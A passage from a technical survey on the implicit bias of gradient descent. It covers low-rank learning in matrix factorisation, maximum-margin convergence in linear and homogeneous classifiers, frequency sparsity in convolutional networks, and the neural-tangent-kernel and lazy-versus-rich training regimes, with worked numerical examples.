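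If that matrix fits the data, training ends there. Otherwise, it is a saddle point of the full problem, and Q still has a positive eigenvalue. The part of U along the corresponding eigenvector grows from near zero, and the rank rises to two. This repeats until Q has no positive eigenvalues.

Li, Luo and Lyu call the explicit version of this procedure greedy low-rank learning. It starts with an empty U and adds one tiny column along the leading eigenvector of Q. It then trains all the columns until they stop changing, and adds another if the result still does not fit the data. Every column can change direction in every phase, unlike in some older greedy methods, which keep the directions they have already found and adjust only the weights on them.

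For the first phase, Li, Luo and Lyu proved that gradient flow follows the greedy path as the initial weights vanish. Their theorem requires the largest eigenvalue of Q at X = 0 to be positive and unique. The initial matrix must also keep a fixed share of its size along the corresponding eigenvector as it shrinks, which any full-rank positive semidefinite matrix scaled towards zero does. If the rank-one path also stays bounded and leads to a matrix that fits, gradient flow has the same end point in the limit. (This last step needs a loss that is locally analytic, as squared error is.)

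The analysis of the later phases assumes that each saddle is a local minimiser among matrices of its rank, and that training approaches it with a large enough component along the next direction of escape. Li, Luo and Lyu expected these conditions to hold in typical problems but left the proof to future work. In their experiments on a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

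Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, gave a similar account without assuming balanced weights. They proved that a network initialised with vanishingly small random weights leaves the saddle at the origin along a rank-one path. They proved this with probability 1 for up to three layers, but only with probability at least one half for deeper networks, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck near the origin. They too left the later steps as a conjecture. In one simulation, a four-layer network learning a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3 went through three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts.

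### A counterexample to the conjecture

The first-phase theorem is enough to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture when applied to a problem that a rank-one matrix with a large nuclear norm can solve. Li, Luo and Lyu used a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix whose only known entries are 1 at position (1, 3), R > 1 at positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images.

One solution, vvᵀ with v = (1, R, 1, R), has rank one and nuclear norm 2R² + 2. The solution of least nuclear norm, with rows (R, 1, 1, R), (1, R, R, 1), (1, R, R, 1) and (R, 1, 1, R), has rank two and nuclear norm 4R. For R = 100 the two norms are 20,002 and 400. For every full-rank starting matrix, gradient flow converges to the rank-one solution as that matrix is scaled towards zero, so the conjecture's conclusion is false here even though all its assumptions hold.

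The result concerns the limit of vanishing initialisation, which is impractical to approach for R = 100. The two largest eigenvalues of Q at the start are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the leading direction grows only slightly faster than the second. For it to become ten times as large while the weights are still small, the entries of U would have to start at around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A milder version with R = 2 is practical. The eigenvalues are then 2.56 and 1.56, and a start of about 0.003 gives the same lead. The nuclear norms are 10 and 8, so the conjecture still fails, though by much less.

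### Why depth makes low rank easier to reach

Greater depth reduces this sensitivity to the initial weights. Suppose the product starts at αI and the greedy search ends after one phase. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the largest and second-largest eigenvalues of Q at the start. Li, Luo and Lyu estimate that, in a two-layer model, the singular values after the first end up on the order of α^(1−μ₂/μ₁). For three or more layers, they proved under an extra regularity condition that training comes within order α of the rank-one solution. If α = 0.0001 and μ₂ is half of μ₁, the two-layer figure is about 0.01 and the deeper one about 0.0001, up to constants. If μ₂ is 90% of μ₁, the two-layer figure rises to about 0.4, while the deeper one stays on the order of 0.0001.

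Deeper networks, however, take longer to leave the origin. The time grows like ln(1/α) for two layers but like α^(−(1−2/N)) for N ≥ 3 layers. For α = 0.0001, the formulas give about 4.6/μ₁ for two layers, 22/μ₁ for three and 50/μ₁ for four.

Li, Luo and Lyu's theorem covers only the first phase, but they expected the advantage of depth to carry over to problems with several phases, and their experiments supported this. The theorem also predicts little benefit from using more than three layers, which is consistent with the matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues.

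### The pattern of observed entries

For two-factor models UVᵀ, Bai and colleagues found that the positions of the observed entries largely determine which description holds. They call a set of observations connected if one can get from any observed entry to any other by moving along rows and columns, stopping only at observed entries. Three small examples, each with one more observation than the last, gave three different outcomes:

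| Known entries, row by row | Connected? | Result from small random weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | No | Neither least nuclear norm nor least rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | No, but each block is complete | Least nuclear norm, not least rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Yes | Least rank, not least nuclear norm |

When the observed entries are disconnected, as when only the diagonal is observed, training splits into separate problems. For a 3 by 3 matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners, 5 in the centre and the other entries unknown, the model learns the corners first and then the centre. It ends at rank two, although rank-one solutions exist.

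One of those is vvᵀ with v = (1, √5, 3), which has nuclear norm 15. The symmetric rank-two solutions that training approaches also have nuclear norm 15, the smallest possible. The norm description is therefore correct here, but more than one solution fits it, and the random initial weights determine which one training approaches. Greedy low-rank learning instead fills the unknown entries with zeros. The two procedures give different results because the rank-one saddle violates one of Li, Luo and Lyu's conditions. At that saddle, the model could still reduce the loss while staying at rank one, by adding the centre entry along the hidden direction already in use.

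Whether the known entries are connected depends on the factorisation. In Li, Luo and Lyu's counterexample, the known entries form two separate groups if rows and columns have their own weights. With UUᵀ, row i and column i share weights, which joins the groups.

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, connected observations consistently led to the lowest rank. They tested every pattern of observations for 3 by 3 matrices, and random patterns for 4 by 4 matrices of rank one to three. They also reconstructed 100 random 10 by 10 matrices of rank one from 19 entries each, the fewest that can suffice. Errors were small for two connected patterns and much larger for a disconnected one.

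The link between connectivity and low rank has been shown only in experiments, and these used small matrices. Bai and colleagues proved that training ends at the lowest rank if it finds the best fit at each rank along the way, but they did not prove that connected observations make it find those fits.

### Noise in the target

Real data rarely have exactly low rank, so it matters whether the low-rank stage of training still occurs when the target is noisy. Wang and Chou proved that it does for a fully observed symmetric target when every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity. Adding a symmetric noise matrix E shifts when this stage begins and ends, and adds at most 2L‖E‖/λ₁ to the gap in effective rank between the product and the target's best rank-L approximation. Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the noise, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the target, and their effective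 rank is again the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value.

For a target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the best rank-two approximation has effective rank 1.5. Noise with ‖E‖ = 0.1 adds at most 0.04 to the gap. The product can be further from that approximation than you would expect from its effective rank, since noise can rotate eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together.

The theorem does not directly address whether gradient descent minimises the norm or the rank, because only one matrix fits the data when every entry is observed. In this setting, the learned matrix has low rank only temporarily during training, so the result supports early stopping.

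### What the greedy search does not guarantee

A search that raises the rank gradually can still miss the lowest rank that fits. Each phase finds at best a local minimum among matrices of the current rank, and the search then moves to a higher rank even if a better minimum exists at the current one. According to *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), finding the lowest-rank matrix that matches a set of observed entries is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to succeed on every problem.

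Diagonal networks, in which each weight is a product of two numbers, give a simple case of failure. Suppose the data require

w₁ + 0.4w₃ = 1 and w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 1.

The sparsest solution is (0, 0, 2.5), with ℓ₁ norm 2.5. Gradient flow from small equal weights approaches (1, 1, 0), which has two nonzero weights but a smaller ℓ₁ norm of 2. The third weight ends near zero because its initial growth rate is 0.8, compared with 1 for each of the others.

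These networks minimise the ℓ₁ norm in the limit of small initial weights, and they also learn in stages. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, give an example in which the weights jump from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first weight becomes positive, returns to zero and then becomes negative. A network can therefore learn in stages and still minimise a norm, and seeing the stages is not enough to predict which solution training will reach.

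In practice, the solutions are also only approximately low-rank. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) reports experiments on a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 3, in which an ordinary full-size factorisation never reached an exactly low-rank solution at any step size or initial scale tried. The bias also depends on the rank of the starting point. *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing* (2020) finds that gradient flow from a high-rank start is in general not biased towards the low-rank matrix that produced the data, whereas a low-rank start gives a much stronger bias.

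No one has yet proved that vanishing initial weights lead to low rank for general measurements. In their 2026 survey, Chou and colleagues expect this bias for two or more layers, by analogy with the results for vectors. Their simulations support this by recovering 20 by 20 matrices of rank 2 from random measurements.

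## What happens when linear networks are trained to classify?

When a linear network is trained with the usual classification losses, its weights keep growing and only their direction converges. In a fully connected network with one output, the limiting direction does not depend on depth or on the size of the initial weights. In a convolutional network, it can depend on both depth and the initial weights.

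Suppose each training example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the network's prediction is the sign of its output f(x). The exponential loss is e^(−yf(x)), and the more common logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))). Both approach zero as yf(x) grows but never reach it.

The simplest case is a single weight vector, f(x) = w·x, trained on linearly separable data, which means that some vector w* classifies every training example correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the gradient is not zero at any finite w, because moving w in the direction of w* lowers the loss on every example. No finite w therefore minimises the loss. With a small enough step size, the loss goes to zero and the length of w goes to infinity.

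Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the classifier's predictions, so they depend only on the direction w/‖w‖. Many directions separate the data, and the implicit bias determines which one training approaches.

### The maximum-margin direction

If the training example (1, 2) from the first section has label +1 instead of a numerical target, every gradient is still a multiple of (1, 2). With squared loss, weights that started at (1, 0) ended at (1.2, 0.4), and this endpoint depended on the starting point. With exponential loss, the part of the weights perpendicular to (1, 2) also never changes, but the part along (1, 2) grows without limit, so the direction of the weights converges to that of (1, 2) from any start.

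With more examples, the limit is the direction with the largest margin, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Soudry and colleagues prove that

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yₙŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the classifier that a hard-margin support vector machine computes, and its margin is 1/‖ŵ‖.

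To see why, replace each xₙ by yₙxₙ, so that all labels become +1. With exponential loss, the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = Σ e^(−w·xₙ) xₙ.

Suppose the examples are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0). At w = (10, 0) their outputs are 10, 10 and 30, so the first two each have a weight of e^(−10) in this sum and the third has e^(−30), about two billionths as much. As w grows, only the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors, still affect the direction of w. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

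Scale that direction so that the support vectors have output 1, and call the result ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ. Let w be any other vector whose outputs are all at least 1. Then

w·ŵ = Σ αₙ w·xₙ ≥ Σ αₙ = ‖ŵ‖²,

so w cannot be shorter than ŵ. In the example, ŵ = (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).

This argument assumes that the direction converges, which Soudry and colleagues prove separately. The logarithm appears because, when the support vectors have outputs near ln t, their gradients have size e^(−ln t) = 1/t, which is also the rate at which ln t grows. The exponential tail of the loss matters, since later work that Soudry and colleagues cite shows that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

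### A slow limit

The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/ln t. In the one-example problem started from (1, 0), the weights are still 8.2 degrees from their final direction when the loss is 10⁻⁶. Halving this angle requires a loss of about 10⁻¹², which takes a million times as long to reach.

A classifier can thus keep changing long after it has fitted the training data. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies any validation example, the loss on that example grows as the weights grow, so the validation loss eventually rises like ln t. The share of wrong predictions may fall at the same time. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, whose validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 between epochs 400 and 4,000 while its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The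 theorem does not cover this nonlinear network, and the improvement is small, but the example shows why a rising validation loss can be a poor reason to stop training.

The limit also depends less on the details of training than with squared loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares the two losses for steepest descent, a family of methods that each measure step length by a different norm. With exponential loss, every method in the family reaches the largest margin for its own norm, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size. Coordinate descent, for example, maximises the margin relative to the ℓ₁ norm. With squared loss, the end point can depend on the step size, and even infinitely small steps need not lead to the solution of least norm.

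### Fully connected networks: the same classifier at every depth

The maximum-margin result extends to models with several layers, but there it first describes the weights of all the layers together. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, study models whose linear map is a homogeneous polynomial in the weights, which covers linear networks with and without convolutions. They assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. The limiting direction of the weights is then a stationary point of the problem

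minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(xₙ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example,

where θ contains the weights of all layers.

What this implies for the classifier depends on how much total squared weight the layers need to produce it. If N numbers multiply to c > 0, the sum of their squares is at least Nc^(2/N), with equality when all N are the same. Similarly, the minimum total squared weight a fully connected network with N layers needs to compute f(x) = β·x is N‖β‖^(2/N). This minimum increases with ‖β‖ whatever the depth, so among networks that satisfy the constraints, the one with the smallest total squared weight computes the shortest β, which is the maximum-margin classifier.

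Gunasekar and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this classifier at every depth, under the same assumptions about convergence. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) prove convergence instead of assuming it. They require the loss at the initial weights to have a nonzero gradient and to be no higher than the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Some such condition is necessary. For example, if the network f(x) = abx should output a positive number at x = 1 but starts with a = −b, gradient flow leads it to the saddle at the origin.

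Their proof uses the conserved difference between neighbouring layers, W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ. With one output, the last layer is a single row and so has rank one. If the weights are balanced, all other layers share its nonzero singular values and also have rank one. Otherwise, for each layer,

‖W_k‖² − σ₁² ≤ D,

where ‖W_k‖ is the Frobenius norm, σ₁ is the largest singular value, and D depends only on the initial weights. The left side is the part of the layer's squared norm outside its strongest mode. If D = 1, that part is at most 1% of the total once the norm reaches 10, and it becomes negligible as the norm grows. The strongest modes of neighbouring layers also line up, so the layers waste no weight on directions that the next layer ignores.

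To prove that the resulting classifier has the maximum margin, Ji and Telgarsky also assume that the support vectors span the input space. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) later removed this assumption, according to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021).

### Convolutional networks: fewer frequencies

Gunasekar and colleagues study linear convolutional networks in which each hidden layer slides one filter across its input, wrapping around at the ends, and the last layer takes a weighted sum. The filters are as wide as the input, so these networks, like fully connected ones, can represent every linear classifier.

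A Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the classifier's coefficient at frequency k, written β̂ₖ, is a product of N numbers, one per layer. The smallest total squared weight that produces β is therefore N times

|β̂₁|^(2/N) + |β̂₂|^(2/N) + ….

For N = 1 the sum is the squared Euclidean norm, because the transform (scaled to be unitary) preserves length. For N = 2 it is the sum of the absolute values, which favours classifiers with few frequencies. More layers strengthen this bias.

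For example, if the only training point is (1, 0, 0, 0), with label +1, both the impulse (1, 0, 0, 0) and the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1) give it an output of 1. The impulse has four Fourier coefficients of ½, while the constant vector has one coefficient of 2 and three zeros.

| Classifier | Euclidean norm | Sum for N = 2 | Sum for N = 3 | Sum for N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.83 |
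| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

A fully connected network of any depth converges in direction to the impulse, which has the smaller Euclidean norm. For a convolutional network, the two classifiers have equal penalties at depth two, and the constant vector has the lower penalty from depth three. The two classifiers generalise differently, since on the shifted input (0, 1, 0, 0) the constant vector still outputs 1 but the impulse outputs 0.

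A three-layer convolutional network is not guaranteed to learn the constant vector, even though that vector has the lower penalty. At depth two, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the limit minimises the penalty, under the added assumption that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. At depth three and above, the penalty is not convex, and they prove only that the limit is a stationary point. Both classifiers in the example are stationary points, although the impulse has the highest penalty among all ways of dividing the required output between the four frequencies with nonnegative coefficients.

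Training reaches one or the other depending on the initial weights. Suppose all three layers start with the same positive coefficient at each frequency. Each β̂ₖ then grows in proportion to β̂ₖ^(4/3), as in Arora and colleagues' equation for singular values. If all four start equal, they stay equal, and training ends in the direction of the impulse. If the constant wave starts at 0.02 and the others at 0.01, the constant wave grows without limit while the others never exceed 1.14, so training ends in the direction of (1, 1, 1, 1). If the alternating wave starts largest instead, training ends in the direction of (1, −1, 1, −1), which has the same penalty.

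Vardi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an equal start in diagonal networks with three or more layers, with inputs in place of frequencies. They train on the single point (1, 1) with all weights starting at 1. The two inputs keep equal strength, although shifting a small amount of strength from either one to the other would reduce the total squared weight.

Practical convolutional networks use several much narrower filters per layer, together with activations. Gunasekar and colleagues expect the bias of these networks to be related to sparsity in frequency but not identical to it.

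### One output or many

Depth makes strong singular values grow faster relative to weak ones. This matters in matrix completion but not in fully connected networks with one output, where the product matrix is a single row and has only one nonzero singular value. In a convolutional network, depth affects the relative growth of different frequencies instead, so it matters even with one output.

With several outputs, the smallest sum of squared weights that lets N layers produce a given product matrix is N times the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/N. This is the same penalty as under weight decay. For one layer it is the squared Frobenius norm, which agrees with Soudry and colleagues' theorem for more than two classes.

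In the 2 by 2 problem with an observed diagonal, the identity and the matrix of ones had the same nuclear norm, which is the two-layer penalty. With three layers, the matrix of ones had the lower penalty. The same comparison applies to classification, where the diagonal entries only have to be positive. With a single layer, the identity has the lower penalty because its Frobenius norm is smaller (1.41 against 2).

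*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* proves a theorem about the nuclear norm for two-factor products UUᵀ trained with exponential loss. The theorem again assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. The limiting direction of U is then a stationary point of a problem whose global solutions give UUᵀ the smallest nuclear norm for the required margin. This holds for any full-rank initialization and for steps of finite size, whereas the conjecture for squared loss required vanishing initial weights and infinitely small steps. The theorem does not establish that training reaches a global solution, and Gunasekar and colleagues left deeper networks with several outputs as an open problem.

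Alignment between layers also becomes harder with several outputs. Bernstein and Uhler (2020), in *Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks*, study when layers that start aligned stay aligned throughout gradient descent, with the directions of their modes fixed. With one output, a start that stays aligned exists for any data the network can fit. With several outputs, squared loss and at least three square layers, one exists only if the input directions of the task's modes are also the principal directions of the inputs. Under the same condition, Saxe and colleagues could extend their solution to inputs that are not white. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues, in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, add that a fully connected network always has an aligned solution among its global minima, though training may not stay aligned on the way there.

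Ji and Telgarsky looked for a similar effect in AlexNet, a nonlinear convolutional network, trained on CIFAR10. In each of its three fully connected layers, the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm was well above the minimum possible for a matrix of that shape. This suggests that a few modes dominate, but it does not show whether neighbouring layers align. The last layer could not become exactly rank one and still distinguish all ten classes, because a rank-one layer without bias terms can predict only two.

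### From linear to nonlinear networks

Part of the theory also applies to nonlinear networks, because the argument about growing weights relies only on homogeneity. A network is homogeneous of order N if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^N. N-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms or skip connections.

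Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of yₙf(xₙ) divided by ‖θ‖^N. Dividing by ‖θ‖^N prevents the network from increasing its margin just by scaling up its weights. For exponential loss summed over the examples, they use the smoothed version

ln(1/L) / ‖θ‖^N,

and prove that under gradient flow it never falls once L is below 1, at which point the network classifies every training example correctly.

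The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the weights grow. Let R = ‖θ‖. The weights move at a speed equal to the length of the gradient, which is at least the outward speed dR/dt, so −dL/dt ≥ (dR/dt)². Homogeneity gives

R dR/dt = N Σ yₙf(xₙ) e^(−yₙf(xₙ)) ≥ N L ln(1/L),

because no single term e^(−yₙf(xₙ)) can exceed the total loss L. Combining the two inequalities shows that ln(1/L) grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as R^N.

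The loss therefore goes to zero and the weights go to infinity. Lyu and Li also prove that any limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the same problem as for linear networks, which is to minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(xₙ; θ) ≥ 1. The result covers logistic loss. It also covers gradient descent with small finite steps if the network is smooth, but ReLU networks are not smooth. No equally general theorem is known for ReLU networks with squared loss.

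In Lyu and Li's experiments, the normalised margin of convolutional networks trained on MNIST kept growing after the networks had fitted the data, but very slowly. It grew much faster when Lyu and Li raised the step size as the loss fell, which brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops at a much higher loss, so practical networks may be far from the limit that the theorem describes.

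The theorem also concerns the size of the weights, not the function they compute. In a linear network, one can calculate how small the weights can be for a given classifier, and so translate a result about weights into one about functions. Soudry and colleagues point out that no general translation is known for nonlinear networks, where many different solutions can also have the same maximum margin in weight space.

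A stationary point may also be far from the best solution. Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected linear networks reach a global optimum of the weight-space problem at every depth, but they give a counterexample for a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons. The training points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron then has zero gradient and never changes, while the first turns towards (0, 1), a direction in which both inputs are small. The first neuron needs a total squared weight of 8 to give both points an output of 1, whereas two neurons handling one point each would need about 3.9 in total.

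This outcome has a positive probability under standard random initialisation, and that probability does not shrink with the scale of the weights. Other choices of the two points make the gap arbitrarily large. The limit is not even a local optimum, since slightly activating the second neuron would lower the total. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues prove that the limit is a local optimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. With three or more layers, that condition does not guarantee a local optimum.

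## What does a network linearised in its weights learn?

A network linearised in its weights learns the function that fits the training data with the smallest change to its initial weights, and its features never change. Ordinary networks train in almost the same way if they are wide enough or have a large enough output scale, and language models may come close to this during fine-tuning. Networks whose features do change can often learn from much less data.

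### The neural tangent kernel

Take any network f(x; θ) with one output and the loss ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient flow moves the weights according to

dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the output for any input x, including inputs outside the training set, changes as

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

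The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x.

This equation is exact for every network, but K usually changes as the weights move. For f(x) = abx, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 1 and raises the output at x = 1 from 2 to 2.5, a² + b² grows from 5 to 5.83, whereas it stays at 5 in the linearised network.

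A constant kernel makes the equation easy to solve. Let H be the matrix of values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of training inputs, and let r be the vector of training errors. Then dr/dt = −Hr, so the part of the error along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). If H is invertible, all the errors go to zero, and the trained network's output for a new input is

f(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀH⁻¹r₀,

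where f₀ is the initial network, r₀ holds its errors and k(x) holds the values K(x, xᵢ). This is kernel regression, a method much older than the neural tangent kernel, applied to the errors of the initial network. By the least-norm argument for linear models, it is also the fit nearest to the initial weights.

The eigenvalues depend on the inputs and the network, but not on the targets. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 MNIST digits and a very wide network, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to an almost constant function, which the network would learn about 42 times faster than the next component, whatever the labels. In a deep linear network trained from small weights, by contrast, the targets also affect how fast each component is learned.

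### Width, scale and lazy training

Very wide networks have an almost constant kernel. Consider a network with n hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation and all the weights start at random values of order 1. The kernel is an average over the n units, so in a wide network it hardly depends on the random draw. To change the output by an amount of order 1, each weight only has to move by about 1/√n, because n small contributions add up. The individual hidden units therefore barely change.

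Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial kernel approaches a fixed limit that depends on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant during training. The proof assumes a smooth activation and widens the layers to infinity one at a time. They also trained four-layer ReLU networks for 200 steps, and the kernel grew visibly at a width of 500 but hardly changed at 10,000.

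Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the underlying cause is scale rather than width. They call training lazy if a model stays close to its linearisation throughout. For squared loss, this happens when

κ = error × curvature / slope²

is much smaller than 1. The error is the distance between the initial outputs and the targets, and the slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small κ means that training can remove the error before the gradients change much. For f(x) = abx with x = 1, the curvature is 1 and the squared slope is a² + b². Starting at (2, 1) with target 2.5 gives κ = 0.1, while starting at (0.01, 0.01) with target 1 gives about 5,000.

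Almost any smooth model can be made lazy by subtracting its initial output, so that it starts at zero, and multiplying the result by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same targets. Chizat and colleagues prove that over a fixed, suitably rescaled training time, the outputs of the model and its linearisation differ by order 1/α. In a homogeneous network, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α, provided the initial output stays bounded.

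The result for wide networks depends on how the sum over the n hidden units is scaled. If the sum is multiplied by 1/√n, κ goes to zero as n grows. If it is multiplied by 1/n, κ need not go to zero, because each unit has to move a substantial distance to change the output. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features, which Simon and colleagues describe as widely accepted. They conclude that the infinite-width limit with a constant kernel is probably the wrong one to study.

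### From the Euclidean to the sparse solution

The scale of the initial weights also connects the linearised network to the deep linear networks of the earlier sections. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solved a model whose behaviour changes smoothly from one to the other as this scale varies. Each weight of a linear model is written as a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and all the uᵢ and vᵢ start at α, so the model's output starts at zero for any α.

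In the running example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, gradient flow multiplies u₁ by some factor and divides v₁ by the same factor. It changes u₂ and v₂ in the same way, but twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. This gives

w₁ = 2α² sinh p, w₂ = 2α² sinh 2p,

where p is −4 times the integral of the error over time, and sinh p = (e^p − e^(−p))/2. Training ends when p is large enough for the weights to fit the data.

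If α is large, p stays small and sinh p is close to p, so the weights move along the line w₂ = 2w₁ towards the Euclidean solution (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, p has to become large, and the exponential growth of sinh makes w₂ much larger than w₁, moving the solution towards the sparse one, (0, 1).

The kernel shows the same transition. It is 4Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢxᵢ′, so at the start it gives both inputs equal weight. The table shows where training ends and how much the kernel's weight on each input has grown by then.

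| 2α² | End point | Growth for input 1 | Growth for input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.40, 0.80) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.81) | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | (0.20, 0.90) | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | (0.07, 0.97) | 7.0 | 97 |

In the top row, the kernel stays nearly constant, so training is lazy. In the bottom row, the trained model gives the second input about 14 times as much weight as the first, which is a simple example of feature learning.

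For any number of inputs and examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training fits the data, it ends at the fit that minimises Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z this is about z²/4, which gives the Euclidean norm. For large z it grows like |z| ln |z|, and the rescaled sum approaches the ℓ₁ norm as α shrinks.

Unlike its linearisation, the full model does not end at the zero-loss weights nearest to its starting point. For 2α² = 0.01, the nearest such weights give about (0.015, 0.99), while gradient flow ends at (0.07, 0.97). The two solutions agree only in the limits of very large and very small α.

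The relative sizes of the initial weights affect the solution in the lazy limit but not in the sparse one. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, the lazy solution changes from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), while small initial weights still lead to (0, 1).

A moderately large α is enough to get very close to the Euclidean solution, but in some problems α must be exponentially small to get close to the ℓ₁ solution. With three or more factors per weight, α can be much larger and still give a solution close to the ℓ₁ one. Woodworth and colleagues suggest this may explain why depth helped in Arora and colleagues' matrix factorisation experiments.

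Width also affects how small the initial weights must be to avoid lazy training. Suppose a matrix is a product UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns and random entries of typical size α. The entries of the product start at about α²√k, but the diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ, which set the speed of learning, start at about α²k. For k = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the product's entries start at about 0.01 and the diagonal entries at about 1. A wide factorisation can therefore be lazy even when its product starts close to zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α²k controls whether training is lazy when the measurements commute, and their matrix completion experiments show the same pattern.

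### Unbalanced layers

Laziness can also come from a difference in size between the layers. In the network f(x) = abx, the difference λ = b² − a² is constant during training. If u = ab and the target is s, then a² + b² = √(λ² + 4u²), so

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u).

For λ = 0 this is the logistic equation of Saxe and colleagues. If |λ| is much larger than s, the square root is almost constant and u approaches s exponentially, as in a linearised network.

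The imbalance stops the network from learning stronger modes before weaker ones. In the earlier task with modes of strength 4 and 1, a balanced network that started at 0.001 half-learned the stronger mode at 1.04τ and the weaker at 3.45τ. With λ = 10 and u starting at zero, the imbalanced network half-learns both at about 0.07τ.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the matrix version exactly. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and initial weights for which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI. The initial weights do not have to be aligned with the modes of the data. The solution gives the output, the hidden representations and the kernel throughout training, for any λ. Dominé and colleagues also show that a common random initialisation approximately satisfies the condition on the weights in wide networks.

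A rich network and a lazy one can compute the same function, so their predictions won't always distinguish them. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, study networks whose second layer starts at zero and whose first layer starts with all its singular values equal to √(2γ). For every γ, gradient flow reaches the linear map of least Frobenius norm that fits the data, but the hidden layer depends on γ. With one output and a solution of length 1, the trained first layer has one singular value of about 1 and the rest at 0.14 when γ = 0.01, whereas all of them are about 14.1 when γ = 100. Only the network with γ = 0.01 has learned a hidden layer specific to the task.

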